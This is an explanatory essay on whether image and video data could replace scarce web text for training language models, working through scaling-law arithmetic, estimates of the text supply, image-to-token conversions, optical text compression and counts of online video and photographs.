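# Can image and video data replace exhausted text in training AI models?

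## What would it mean for images and video to replace text?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train one by having it predict a huge amount of writing, mostly from the public web, and adjusting it after every guess. Models have improved largely because developers increased both the amount of writing and the computing power used to train them. But the supply of writing is limited, and since about 2022 researchers have tried to estimate when developers will have used all of it that is worth using. Images and video seem like the natural next source because people make a great deal of both and current models can already process them. Whether they can replace text depends partly on how much text remains and partly on what "replace" means.

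### Why models need more text as they grow

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. It takes most of the computing and gives the model most of its knowledge. In the pretraining described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, an untrained model receives passages of about 8,000 tokens from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and at each point it predicts the next token from the ones before. A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, usually a word or a piece of one. In English it averages about 0.8 of a word, so a novel of 100,000 words is roughly 125,000 tokens.

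The predictions are probabilities, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 1/4, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. The average loss over a large sample measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given four tokens equal probability. Text loss means the average loss on text that comes without images.

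Loss falls in a regular way as models and training sets grow. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity, and the one that forecasters of data use most comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from many training runs. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The middle term is a penalty for a model that is too small, and the last term is a penalty for too little data. Enlarging the model without adding data shrinks only the middle term.

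Computing power ties N and D together. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so the total computation is C = 6ND. With C fixed, a developer can afford a large model that reads little or a small one that reads a lot. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. It lies where shifting a little computation from parameters to data, or back, no longer helps, which in the formula means αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Hoffmann and colleagues found the two exponents to be close, so the best N and the best D rise more or less in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

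D = √(20C/6)

A hundred times the computation therefore calls for about ten times the text. Developers who keep buying chips have to keep finding data.

In practice, developers often "overtrain", going well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run than an equally capable large one. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the Chinese company DeepSeek's two new models trained on 33 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token. By C = 6ND, that is about 10²⁵ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with that much compute would use a little under 6 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough, since the rule of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, but DeepSeek's model clearly trained on more tokens than the rule suggests.

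### How much text there is

The standard estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2024) by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI. The paper revises their 2022 forecast and counts several stocks.

| Stock of text | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | Range (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
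| Indexed web, the pages a search engine can find | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and messages | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Effective stock of public text | about 300 | 100 to 1,000 |

The ranges are 95% intervals, except for the effective stock, where the interval is 90%.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, that the average page carries 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens for the indexed web, and a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each has a median of 510 trillion. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They estimate the size of the whole web from the amount of text that internet users upload each year. That figure is an upper bound,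 and much of the text it includes is of little use to developers because private messages raise legal problems and rival companies control the closed platforms.

Estimating the effective stock of text from the indexed web takes two adjustments. Filtering experiments suggest that only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on. Models can also train on the same text several times and still improve, so Villalobos and colleagues multiply the remaining amount by up to five.

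They then projected demand by extending the historical growth of training sets (about 2.4 times a year) and by applying the formula above to a forecast of computing power, and gave the two projections equal weight. In the median case, demand reaches supply in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. At that point, training a compute-optimal model would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which by the formula means 400 trillion tokens. The paper's charts show the effective stock at about that level, while its summary gives a rounder, slightly lower figure of 300 trillion. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward to 2027.

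In this model, the size of the stock has little effect on the date when it runs out. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, doubling the supply delays the shortage by less than ten months, and even a tenfold increase in the effective stock delays it by less than three years. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that all the closed platforms and private messages together, roughly two quadrillion tokens before any filtering, would delay it by about a year and a half. The same reasoning applies to any new source, including images and video, which would have to be much larger than the existing stock of text to delay the shortage for long.

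Training would not stop when the stock of text ran out. Developers could keep enlarging their models with the training set fixed at 300 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would yield as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training would have. Performance would then plateau, because the data term B/D^β in the scaling law stays the same however large the model becomes. A replacement for text would have to reduce that term.

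### Is text already exhausted?

The published sizes of training sets do not support the claim that AI models have already run out of human-made data. Elon Musk made this claim in January 2025, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune.

The largest text set that a developer disclosed in 2025 was Alibaba's, with about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek disclosed 33 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI's list of training sets gives 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 models of April 2025, but those models train on images as well as text. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used 15.5 trillion tokens for the text model in *Kimi K2* (2025). For its successor, it added about 15 trillion more that mix text with visual data, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Epoch AI lists a much larger number, 150 trillion tokens, for OpenAI's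 gpt-oss-120b, but this appears to be inferred from computing power. The list gives that model 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and dividing by six times the roughly 5 billion parameters it uses per token yields almost the same figure.

Thirty-six trillion tokens is about 1% of the whole web, 7% of the indexed web, and 12% of the effective stock, so text in general is not exhausted.

Whether high-quality text has run out is harder to judge and depends largely on how it is defined. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues defined it as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated works such as books and scientific papers. They estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to have used it up by 2024. The largest training sets are now more than three times that size. But the team dropped this definition in 2024, after other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text can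 work better than curated collections. That finding raised their estimate of the supply fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it again.

The older view still appears in recent papers. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) treats high-quality text as already exhausted, and compares a supply growing by 3% a year with use growing about fourfold. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), from the same month, still places exhaustion a few years away. Both cite the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues and neither offers a new count, so they disagree over how to interpret the same analysis.

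A better reason to take the shortage seriously is that the largest disclosed training sets are now about as large as the estimated supply of usable text in Common Crawl, the free archive that most open datasets start from. If 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, Common Crawl holds somewhere between 13 and 52 trillion usable tokens. The indexed web should hold between about 50 and 200 trillion, which is still more than the largest disclosed sets. This fits what developers report. *Kimi K2* describes high-quality human data as "increasingly limited", and *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* (Landymore, 2026) describes companies buying old and rare books for their text. Companies would hardly go to this trouble if good text were still plentiful online, though the books also show that some good text has never been online.

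The trend in disclosed dataset sizes is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Growth of 2.4 times a year from there would give 36 trillion in 2025, which is what Alibaba reported, and 86 trillion in 2026, when DeepSeek reported only 33 trillion. Developers may have stopped finding new text worth adding, or the largest datasets may just have become secret. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba released no information about its newer model's training data at launch, and the leading American companies publish very little. Any of these companies may have used several times more than 36 trillion tokens.

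Developers who publish the size of a training set often say little about what it contains. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open model releases. They found the size of the training data in 37, an adequate breakdown by subject in three, and an adequate breakdown by language in two. Readers usually cannot tell how much of a training set was written by people. *K2-Horizon*, an exception, reports that four of its models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and that about 10 trillion of the project's pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning generated by other models.

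On this evidence, "exhausted" is too strong a word for high-quality text as well, at least for the datasets that have been described. Developers do have little good text left that they can collect cheaply from the open web.

### Three meanings of "replace"

Suppose a developer has a video of a physics lecture in which the lecturer swings a pendulum and writes equations on a blackboard. The developer could use it in three different ways, and people who say that video will replace text may mean any of them.

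The developer could transcribe the speech, copy out the equations and discard the pictures, using visual data only as a source of more text. Alibaba already does something similar. For Qwen3, it adapted Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, to extract text for the training set. Replacement in this sense is the easiest to test, because the output is ordinary text and the ordinary scaling law should apply. The test requires estimates of how many tokens the world's recordings and scanned pages would yield, how many of those duplicate text already on the web, and how many errors the extraction leaves behind. A training run could then check whether a trillion extracted tokens lower text loss about as much as a trillion tokens of good web text.

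The developer could instead keep the pictures. Software cuts or encodes each frame into visual tokens, and the model trains on these along with the words. The hope is for transfer, which means that training on one kind of data improves performance on another. For example, a model that has seen the pendulum might predict sentences about pendulums better. Testing for transfer to text requires controlled experiments that measure text loss. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* claims that joint training improves both language and vision. This may well be right, but establishing it would require a comparison with a second model that has the same design and is trained on the same text without pictures.

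A developer with unused text needs to know whether a visual token helps more than the text token it displaces, but one who has run out should compare visual data with another pass over the old text, which is much easier to beat. The results of such experiments can be summarized as an exchange rate, the number of text tokens that would lower text loss as much as one multimodal token does. (A multimodal token is any token in image-text or video data, whether it represents part of a picture or the accompanying words.) At an invented rate of 0.1, for example, a quadrillion multimodal tokens would lower text loss as much as 100 trillion text tokens. We therefore can't judge whether there is enough visual data to replace text until someone has measured the rate. Villalobos and colleagues judged that existing images and video are too few to prevent a shortage, but they relied on an assumed conversion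 from pictures to text tokens.

Finally, the developer might not care about text loss at all. A model that has watched thousands of pendulums may be able to predict where one will be in half a second, which is useful to a robot but rarely written down. Video would then replace text as the driver of progress by teaching abilities that text does not. Villalobos and colleagues don't include this possibility in their forecast, but they say that the right data depends on the skills one wants, and that models will probably have to learn from the real world eventually to know more about it than people do. The relevant tests involve tasks such as judging distances, predicting how objects will move or steering a machine. They compare a model trained on video with a text-only model that had similar computing power, and the case for video is strongest where the text-only model stops improving as it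 grows. A model could do well on all of these tasks with no change in its text loss, so a poor exchange rate would not be a reason to reject video for this purpose.

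## How many text tokens is one image worth?

Published estimates range from about 2 to 1,024 text tokens per image, and a calculation based on file size would give half a million. The figures differ so much because they measure different things: the disk space an image takes up, the number of tokens an encoder turns it into, or how much it helps a model predict the accompanying words. A developer short of text would rather know how much training on the image improves a model's understanding of other text. None of the three methods measures that, but forecasts of the data supply have had to rely on them.

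### Storage size

In its analysis of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI puts a high-resolution photograph at about 2 megabytes and an hour of high-definition video at about 1 gigabyte. At 4 bytes per text token, the photograph would be worth 500,000 tokens, as much text as four novels.

File size depends heavily on compression, which is why Villalobos and colleagues avoided it as a unit. For example, some experiments in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used images of 64 by 64 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, each image takes 12,288 bytes. One encoder turned it into 1,024 codes of 10 bits each, or 1,280 bytes, and another turned it into 256 codes of 12 bits each, or 384 bytes. At four bytes per text token, the same image is worth 3,072, 320 or 96 tokens. The shorter versions lose some detail, but the byte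 counts don't show whether that detail mattered.

Measuring each image by its smallest possible file wouldn't solve the problem either. Random static hardly compresses, so it would count as the most valuable picture of its size, even though a model can learn almost nothing from it.

### Tokens from an encoder

Before a language model can process a picture, an encoder has to turn it into visual tokens. A common method is to cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and make one token from each. At that size, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, and many encoders then merge neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence. A visual token is a list of numbers in some systems and an entry from a fixed dictionary, like a text token, in others.

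Epoch AI collected several counts of tokens per image. Meta's Chameleon model uses 1,024 tokens for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. In June 2024, OpenAI charged GPT-4o users for 255 tokens per image of that size. A tokenizer from Yu et al. (2023) uses 256 tokens per image, and a more compact one from Yu et al. (2024) uses 32 for an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

The two research tokenizers have dictionaries of different sizes, and Epoch AI adjusts for this. Picking one entry from a dictionary of V entries takes log₂ V bits. A typical text dictionary has 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) entries, so a text token can carry up to 16 bits. The 2023 tokenizer has 2¹⁸ entries and the compact one has 2¹¹, which gives

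256 × 18/16 = 288 text tokens

32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens

Epoch AI rounds the first figure to 290 and uses it as the top of its range. It leaves out Chameleon's 1,024 because the other evidence suggests a lower value. Its central guess for an image is the second figure, 22, because it expects encoders to become more efficient.

This adjustment is shaky because log₂ V is only the most that a token could carry. Text is quite predictable, so most text tokens carry far less than 16 bits, and visual tokens may fall short of their maximum by more or less than text tokens do. Measurements by Henighan and colleagues, given in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), allow a rough check. For the encoder with 256 codes of 12 bits, the dictionary adjustment gives 256 × 12/16 = 192 text tokens. But they estimate that even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1,047 nats per image, and their best models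 had a loss of 2.6 nats per token on captions. Dividing the image loss by the caption loss gives about 400 text tokens, so the measured losses raise the count of 256 instead of lowering it.

Larger dictionaries also do not reliably make images easier to learn from. In *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) continued training small Qwen3 language models on text and images together, using several image tokenizers that all produce 256 tokens per image. Within one family of tokenizers, the dictionary ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 entries. By Epoch AI's method, an image would be worth 160 text tokens with the smallest dictionary and 224 with the largest. But the models' joint learning of images and text did not improve steadily as the dictionary grew.

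The bigger problem is that developers choose how many visual tokens to use for an image. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) compared models on the same scanned pages, and their averages ranged from 64 to 6,790 visual tokens per page. A higher-resolution setting produces more tokens and perhaps fewer reading errors, but it doesn't add to the world's supply of data.

### How much an image helps to predict text

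Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a picture is worth a thousand words. They trained models on pairs of images and captions from the web, shrinking every image to 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. One set of models received the image first and predicted the caption. The researchers compared these models' loss on captions when given the real image and when given a blank one. The difference is an estimate of the mutual information between picture and caption, which is how much the picture reduces the model's uncertainty about the words.

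A model that was never trained on blank images may predict badly when given one because the input is unfamiliar, which makes the real image look more helpful than it is. So the researchers first trained the models for another 10,000 steps on an even mixture of real and blank images. Without this step, the measured information was about twice as large.

With it, the picture was worth about 8 nats, which means that seeing the picture multiplied the probability the model gave to the whole caption by e⁸, or roughly 3,000. At 2.6 nats per token and 3.4 per word, 8 nats is about three tokens of text, or between two and three words.

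Three is probably too low for an ordinary photograph. The images were tiny. The measured information grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, and the largest models had only about a billion parameters. Models trained in the opposite direction, to predict the image from the caption, gave much higher values, although mutual information is in theory the same both ways. The captions also limited the estimate, because an image can't share more information with its caption than the caption contains. An image with a five-word caption can't score more than five words. Many of the captions also had little to do with their images.

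The whole picture contains far more information than its caption. Henighan and colleagues put the total in a 32-by-32 image at about 6,800 nats, which at 2.6 nats per token is some 2,600 text tokens. The caption accounts for about a tenth of one percent of that. Much of the rest must be the exact colours of individual pixels, but a very small share of the nats seems to hold some of the most useful information. When the researchers retrained their image models to name the object in a picture, larger models kept getting better at it even after their predictions of pixels had almost stopped improving.

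Villalobos and colleagues needed a single number for their forecast and took the geometric mean of two extremes. The low one was the three tokens from Henighan and colleagues, and the high one was the few hundred tokens that standard encoders produce. Taking "a few hundred" as 300,

√(3 × 300) = √900 = 30

The geometric mean of 3 and 300 is 30, a sensible choice when the order of magnitude is uncertain, because it is ten times the low figure and a tenth of the high one. An ordinary average would have been about 150, and the low figure would hardly have affected it. But the low figure measures the information an image gives about its caption, while the high one counts the slots an encoder sets aside, so their mean does not measure anything itself. Using Chameleon's 1,024 as the high figure would have raised the geometric mean to 55.

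| Basis | Working | Text tokens per image |
|---|---|---|
| Help in predicting a caption, 32 × 32 pixels | 8 ÷ 2.6 | about 3 |
| Compact tokenizer, adjusted for dictionary size | 32 × 11/16 | 22 |
| Middle value of Villalobos and colleagues | √(3 × 300) | 30 |
| GPT-4o's pricing, 512 × 512 pixels | none | 255 |
| 2023 tokenizer, adjusted for dictionary size | 256 × 18/16 | 288 |
| Chameleon, 512 × 512 pixels | none | 1,024 |
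| File size of a photograph | 2,000,000 ÷ 4 | 500,000 |

Both forecasts count each second of video as one image, which is probably generous. Villalobos and colleagues point out that the useful part of a video may be the speech, and that people speak at most four or five tokens per second. Epoch AI adds that successive frames repeat each other, so a second of video takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, compared with 2 for a photograph. Its final range for an image or a second of video is 2 to 290 text tokens, which it calls "an extremely rough guess". This conversion alone makes any total for the world's visual data that uses it uncertain by a factor of 145.

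### LeCun's four-year-old

The best-known claim that visual data dwarfs text uses the byte yardstick. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, set it out in a 2024 interview, recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A large language model, LeCun said, trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second. The sums are

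Text: 10¹³ × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Sight: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

So the child has taken in over 50 times as much. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces a written version that derives the 20 megabytes per second from two eyes, each with a million nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes per second. At LeCun's two bytes per token, one second of sight would be worth 10 million text tokens, whereas Villalobos and colleagues would put it at 30.

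LeCun has since changed the numbers. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a later version in which the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second and the model trains on 10¹⁴ bytes. Sixteen thousand hours at that rate come to 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10¹⁴. The child's fiftyfold lead is gone, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that the child has taken in "about the same amount". The text estimate rose because training sets grew, and the new figure is reasonable, since Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens come to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes at 4 bytes per token. But LeCun also cut the estimate for the optic nerve by a factor of twenty, and an estimate that changes so much can't support a precise comparison.

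Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is already highly compressed and holds more knowledge per byte than raw vision. The arithmetic seems right to me, though text can be compressed further too.

The models of Henighan and colleagues needed 2.6 nats, or 3.75 bits, per token of caption text, so they could in principle have compressed each 4-byte token about eightfold. Ordinary video files are several hundred times smaller than the raw pixels they represent. The signal in the optic nerve would shrink by less because the retina has already compressed it, but the amount can't be determined from LeCun's calculation.

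LeCun told Fridman that language only approximately describes what people perceive, and that most of what they know about handling objects never gets put into words. This may well be true, but it is an argument about content, separate from the one about bytes. LeCun's argument supports using video to teach abilities that text doesn't, and it would hold even if the eye took in fewer bytes than a model's training text contains.

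In the written version that Le reproduces, LeCun also concedes that video is more redundant than text, but replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. Self-supervised learning means hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest, which would be impossible if the parts had nothing in common. But not every redundant byte is useful. Once a model can predict that a bedroom wall will stay where it is, another hour of the wall teaches it almost nothing. LeCun's own research also suggests this. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called attempts to learn good representations by reconstructing missing parts of images and video "a complete failure", and argued for models that ignore details such as the texture of a carpet. If a good learner should discard most of the bytes, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

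People born blind learn to speak, reason and find their way around without taking in any of these bytes, which is a problem for any argument that rests on sight. LeCun replies in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that blind children get the data through touch. This preserves the broader claim that children learn from their senses, but the estimate of 20 megabytes per second was for the eyes and doesn't apply to touch. A defender would need a byte count for touch and a reason to think that the count matters.

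Children's language learning is better evidence for LeCun's view. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately high estimate of about 105 million words heard by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. That is about 130 million tokens, and Alibaba's training set is more than 250,000 times larger. Children may make up the difference through their senses, or human brains may learn more from each word. Blind children's command of language suggests that sight can't be the whole explanation.

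### Text printed as an image

Researchers have also measured how much text a visual token can hold, by printing text as an image and having a model read it back. The comparison is exact because the image contains a known number of text tokens.

Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek built a model for this purpose. Its encoder cuts a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and merges them sixteen to one, leaving 256 visual tokens. Smaller versions of the page give 100 or 64 tokens. A language model with 3 billion parameters, about 570 million of them active at a time, then writes out the text. The researchers tested it on 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens each. Compression is the number of text tokens divided by the number of visual tokens, and precision measures how closely the output matched the page.

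| Text tokens on the page | Pages | With 64 visual tokens | With 100 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 700 | 7 | 10.5×, 96.5% | 6.7×, 98.5% |
| 800 to 900 | 28 | 13.2×, 83.8% | 8.5×, 96.8% |
| 1,000 to 1,100 | 11 | 16.5×, 79.3% | 10.6×, 91.5% |
| 1,200 to 1,300 | 4 | 19.7×, 59.1% | 12.6×, 87.1% |

The model read nearly everything correctly at up to about tenfold compression. Near twentyfold, it got about 60% right, though that figure comes from only four pages. Newspaper pages, which contain 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens each, needed several hundred visual tokens or more.

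These visual tokens can each hold ten text tokens, compared with roughly one under the dictionary adjustment, because they don't come from a dictionary. Each one leaves the merging step as a list of 1,024 numbers, which has ample room for the few hundred bits that identify ten words. The language model can also use what it has learned about English to fill in a blurred word from its neighbours, so some of the image's apparent capacity is knowledge stored in the model. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues which found that DeepSeek's model relies heavily on such guesses.

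Most later work has aimed to make the method practical for long documents. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) redesigned the encoder, which according to *RAGOCR* (2026) helps the model follow the reading order of complicated layouts. *RAGOCR* also describes Glyph, a system that automatically searches for the font size, layout and resolution that fit the most text without reducing accuracy. *LatentPress* (2026) converted the documents of a question-answering test into page images, used the first DeepSeek-OCR model to transcribe them, and passed the transcripts to a text-only model. At 111 visual tokens per page, the compression was about 6.5-fold.

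Much higher ratios are possible if the model doesn't have to recover the exact words. *Optical Reasoning* (2026) printed the worked reasoning for algebra problems as images and gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an eightyfold reduction in reasoning tokens (98.75% fewer), the model still did better than with no reasoning. This is a weak test, because a few legible numbers might be enough to pass it.

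*When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* also reports that models recognize printed text more reliably than they use it. It cites other 2026 studies in which faithful compression did not guarantee success at the task, and in which there were sharp limits on how much information each visual token could hold. Ten text tokens per visual token is a fair estimate for clean English and a model trained to read it, but it is probably too optimistic for other uses.

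### What a natural image teaches

The estimate that one visual token can hold ten text tokens comes from images of pages full of text. At that rate, a photograph encoded as 256 visual tokens could hold at most 2,560 text tokens' worth of information. It may hold much less, because the encoder produces 256 tokens for a clear blue sky just as it does for an encyclopedia page. Counting every picture as 2,560 text tokens could therefore greatly overstate how much the world's pictures hold compared with its writing.

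Printing text as an image does not add to the supply of training text. A trillion text tokens printed on pages and encoded as 100 billion visual tokens still contain the same writing. This may save computation, because the model processes a shorter sequence, but a developer who has run out of text gains new material only from pages that nobody has yet turned into digital text.

Photographs raise a further difficulty because they have no correct transcript. Wei and colleagues could train their model to read because every page came with its text, and such material made up 70% of the training data. A photograph of a street shows the positions of the cars, the time of day, the style of the buildings and the grain of the asphalt. Which of these a model learns depends on what training rewards it for predicting. Li and colleagues found that tokenizers that reproduce images more accurately do not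 necessarily make images and text easier to learn together. When they trained one tokenizer to capture the meaning of images as well as their appearance, joint learning improved even though the tokenizer reproduced images less accurately.

How much a model learns from an image also depends on what it already knows. The thousandth photograph of a golden retriever has as many bytes and visual tokens as the first, and shares as much information with its caption, but a model that has seen the other 999 will learn much less from it. None of the conversions in use, which range from 3 to 1,024 tokens per image, accounts for this.

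## How much image and video data is there, and who can use it?

Random samples of YouTube suggest that it holds roughly 9 trillion seconds of public video. People take between one and two trillion photographs a year, though that figure is a rough guess and many of the photographs never go online. Ten years of photographs plus everything on YouTube would be equivalent to between 60 trillion and 20,000 trillion text tokens, depending on how many tokens one picture is worth. Developers can use far less than that, because much of the footage is of little use for training and a few companies control access to the rest.

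### Counting videos

*Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) estimated that YouTube had about 10 billion public videos at the end of 2022. YouTube doesn't publish the total, but every video has an 11-character identifier in its web address. The researchers tried identifiers at random and calculated the total from how often they reached a real video.

This takes a lot of time and computing, so the team later switched to a shortcut. A search for the first few characters of an identifier returns up to 20 videos whose identifiers begin that way. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) used it to collect 246,381 random videos for *One Platform, Four Languages*, which cites a count of nearly 15 billion YouTube videos for June 2024. Boston University's *YouTube Turns 20* gives 20 billion uploads by the site's twentieth birthday in 2025. The research firm Omdia, which also used sampling,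 put the total at 29 billion in December 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026).

The last jump is plausible despite its size. Fourteen billion more videos in 18 months is about 25 million a day, and YouTube reports more than 20 million uploads a day.

*TubeCensus* (2026) uses a different method to give a lower bound on the number of YouTube videos. The researchers gathered the identifiers of 106 million channels, largely from pages saved by the Internet Archive, and counted the videos on a sample of them. The average was 46.3 videos per channel, or about 4.9 billion in total. Comparing this with the earlier random samples, they conclude that their channels cover 30 to 36% of YouTube. Against Omdia's newer total, the share would be only 15 to 18%.

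For training, the amount of footage matters more than the number of videos. Epoch AI multiplied 14 billion videos by an average length of 615 seconds to get 8.6 trillion seconds, then rounded this up to 10 trillion for the whole internet. Omdia's figure for YouTube is 280,000 years of video, or 8.8 trillion seconds.

These two totals are closer than they should be. Omdia counted about 15 billion more videos than Epoch AI but only 0.2 trillion more seconds, so the additional videos would have to average 15 seconds each. Omdia reports that Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical clips, make up over 90% of new uploads, but in the four languages that McGrady and colleagues studied, videos uploaded in 2023 averaged between 145 seconds (Hindi) and 460 seconds (English). Even at 145 seconds each, 15 billion videos would add about 2 trillion seconds. At least one of the estimates must therefore be wrong,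 though probably not by enough to change the order of magnitude.

Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar total from the rate of uploads. They used YouTube's statement that users upload 500 hours of video every minute:

500 hours × 3,600 seconds × 525,600 minutes ≈ 0.95 trillion seconds a year

They assumed that this rate had held for ten years, which gives 9.5 trillion seconds. The number of uploads has not been that steady. According to *How big is YouTube?*, users posted over 4 billion videos in 2023 alone, out of 13.3 billion then on the site. But videos have also become shorter, and the total is close to the estimate from the random samples.

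Much less is known about the other platforms. The best evidence is for TikTok, from *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked out how TikTok generates its post identifiers, which let them request nearly every post from one hour in April 2024 and from one minute of every hour over a full day. They estimate that users made 269 million posts that day, and the videos they retrieved averaged about 20 seconds.

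269 million × 20.4 seconds × 365 ≈ 2 trillion seconds a year

That is twice the 0.95 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues assumed for YouTube. But much of it soon becomes unavailable. The researchers could retrieve only about 5 million of the 12 million posts from the sampled hour. Users or TikTok had deleted about 23%, users had made another 23% private, and 7% were under review. If the same share survives from every hour, TikTok adds a little under 0.9 trillion seconds of lasting public video a year. A few years of that would add substantially to YouTube's 9 trillion, so Epoch AI's round figure of 10 trillion for the entire internet is probably too low.

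### Counting photographs

Nobody has sampled the world's photographs in this way. Epoch AI and Villalobos and colleagues both rely on a 2021 estimate by Lee of how many pictures people take, but Villalobos and colleagues put the number at "a couple trillion" a year and Epoch AI puts it at about one trillion. Villalobos and colleagues add in a footnote that their number fits an average of 100 pictures per person per year, but for 8 billion people that average gives 0.8 trillion, which is closer to Epoch AI's figure.

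One trillion photographs a year for ten years makes 10 trillion, which Epoch AI gives as the possible number of images on the internet. But this figure counts all photographs taken, including many that stay on a phone or in a private backup and others that are near-copies from the same burst of shots. It also leaves out drawings, diagrams, screenshots and scanned pages, some of which may be more useful for training a model than a holiday photograph.

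Researchers have collected far fewer images from the open web. CommonPool, a collection drawn from Common Crawl and released in 2023, has 12.8 billion images with captions, about 0.13% of 10 trillion. The web has many more images without usable captions, and social media platforms hold more still, but a developer who planned on 10 trillion would need access to people's private photo libraries.

### From seconds to tokens

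To compare these stocks with text, Villalobos and colleagues used their conversion of 30 text tokens per image, a midpoint between two very different measurements. For images, the published total is 300 trillion tokens, which follows from one trillion photographs a year:

1 trillion × 10 years × 30 = 300 trillion

With the couple of trillion mentioned in their text, the total would have been 600 trillion.

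The video calculation has one more step. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed that it also holds 7% of the world's online video, and divided by 0.07:

0.946 trillion seconds × 10 years × 30 = 284 trillion

284 trillion ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4,050 trillion

But their published total is 1,350 trillion, a third of this. They also give 100 trillion for YouTube alone, where their stated assumptions lead to 284 trillion. Both published numbers fit a conversion of 10 tokens per second:

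0.946 trillion × 10 × 10 = 95 trillion

95 trillion ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,350 trillion

The match is so close that the team probably used 10 tokens per second, although the paper gives 30. They don't explain the difference. Ten may be the better value if speech is most of what a model can use in a video.

The number of tokens assumed per image or second of video affects the totals much more than this discrepancy does. The table below varies only that number and gives totals in trillions of text tokens.

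| Tokens per image or second | 10 trillion images | YouTube alone | All video, if YouTube is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 28 | 405 |
| 10 | 100 | 95 | 1,350 |
| 22 | 220 | 208 | 2,970 |
| 30 | 300 | 284 | 4,050 |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 9,690 | 138,000 |

At 3 tokens, YouTube amounts to slightly less than the 36 trillion tokens of text Alibaba used to train Qwen3. The estimate rises to 19 times the text on the indexed web at 1,024 tokens.

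The total also depends heavily on the traffic share, because dividing by 0.07 multiplies it by 14, from 9.5 trillion seconds to 135 trillion. Epoch AI started from the same 7% but concluded that the internet as a whole probably doesn't have much more video than YouTube does, because YouTube's share of all traffic is already so high.

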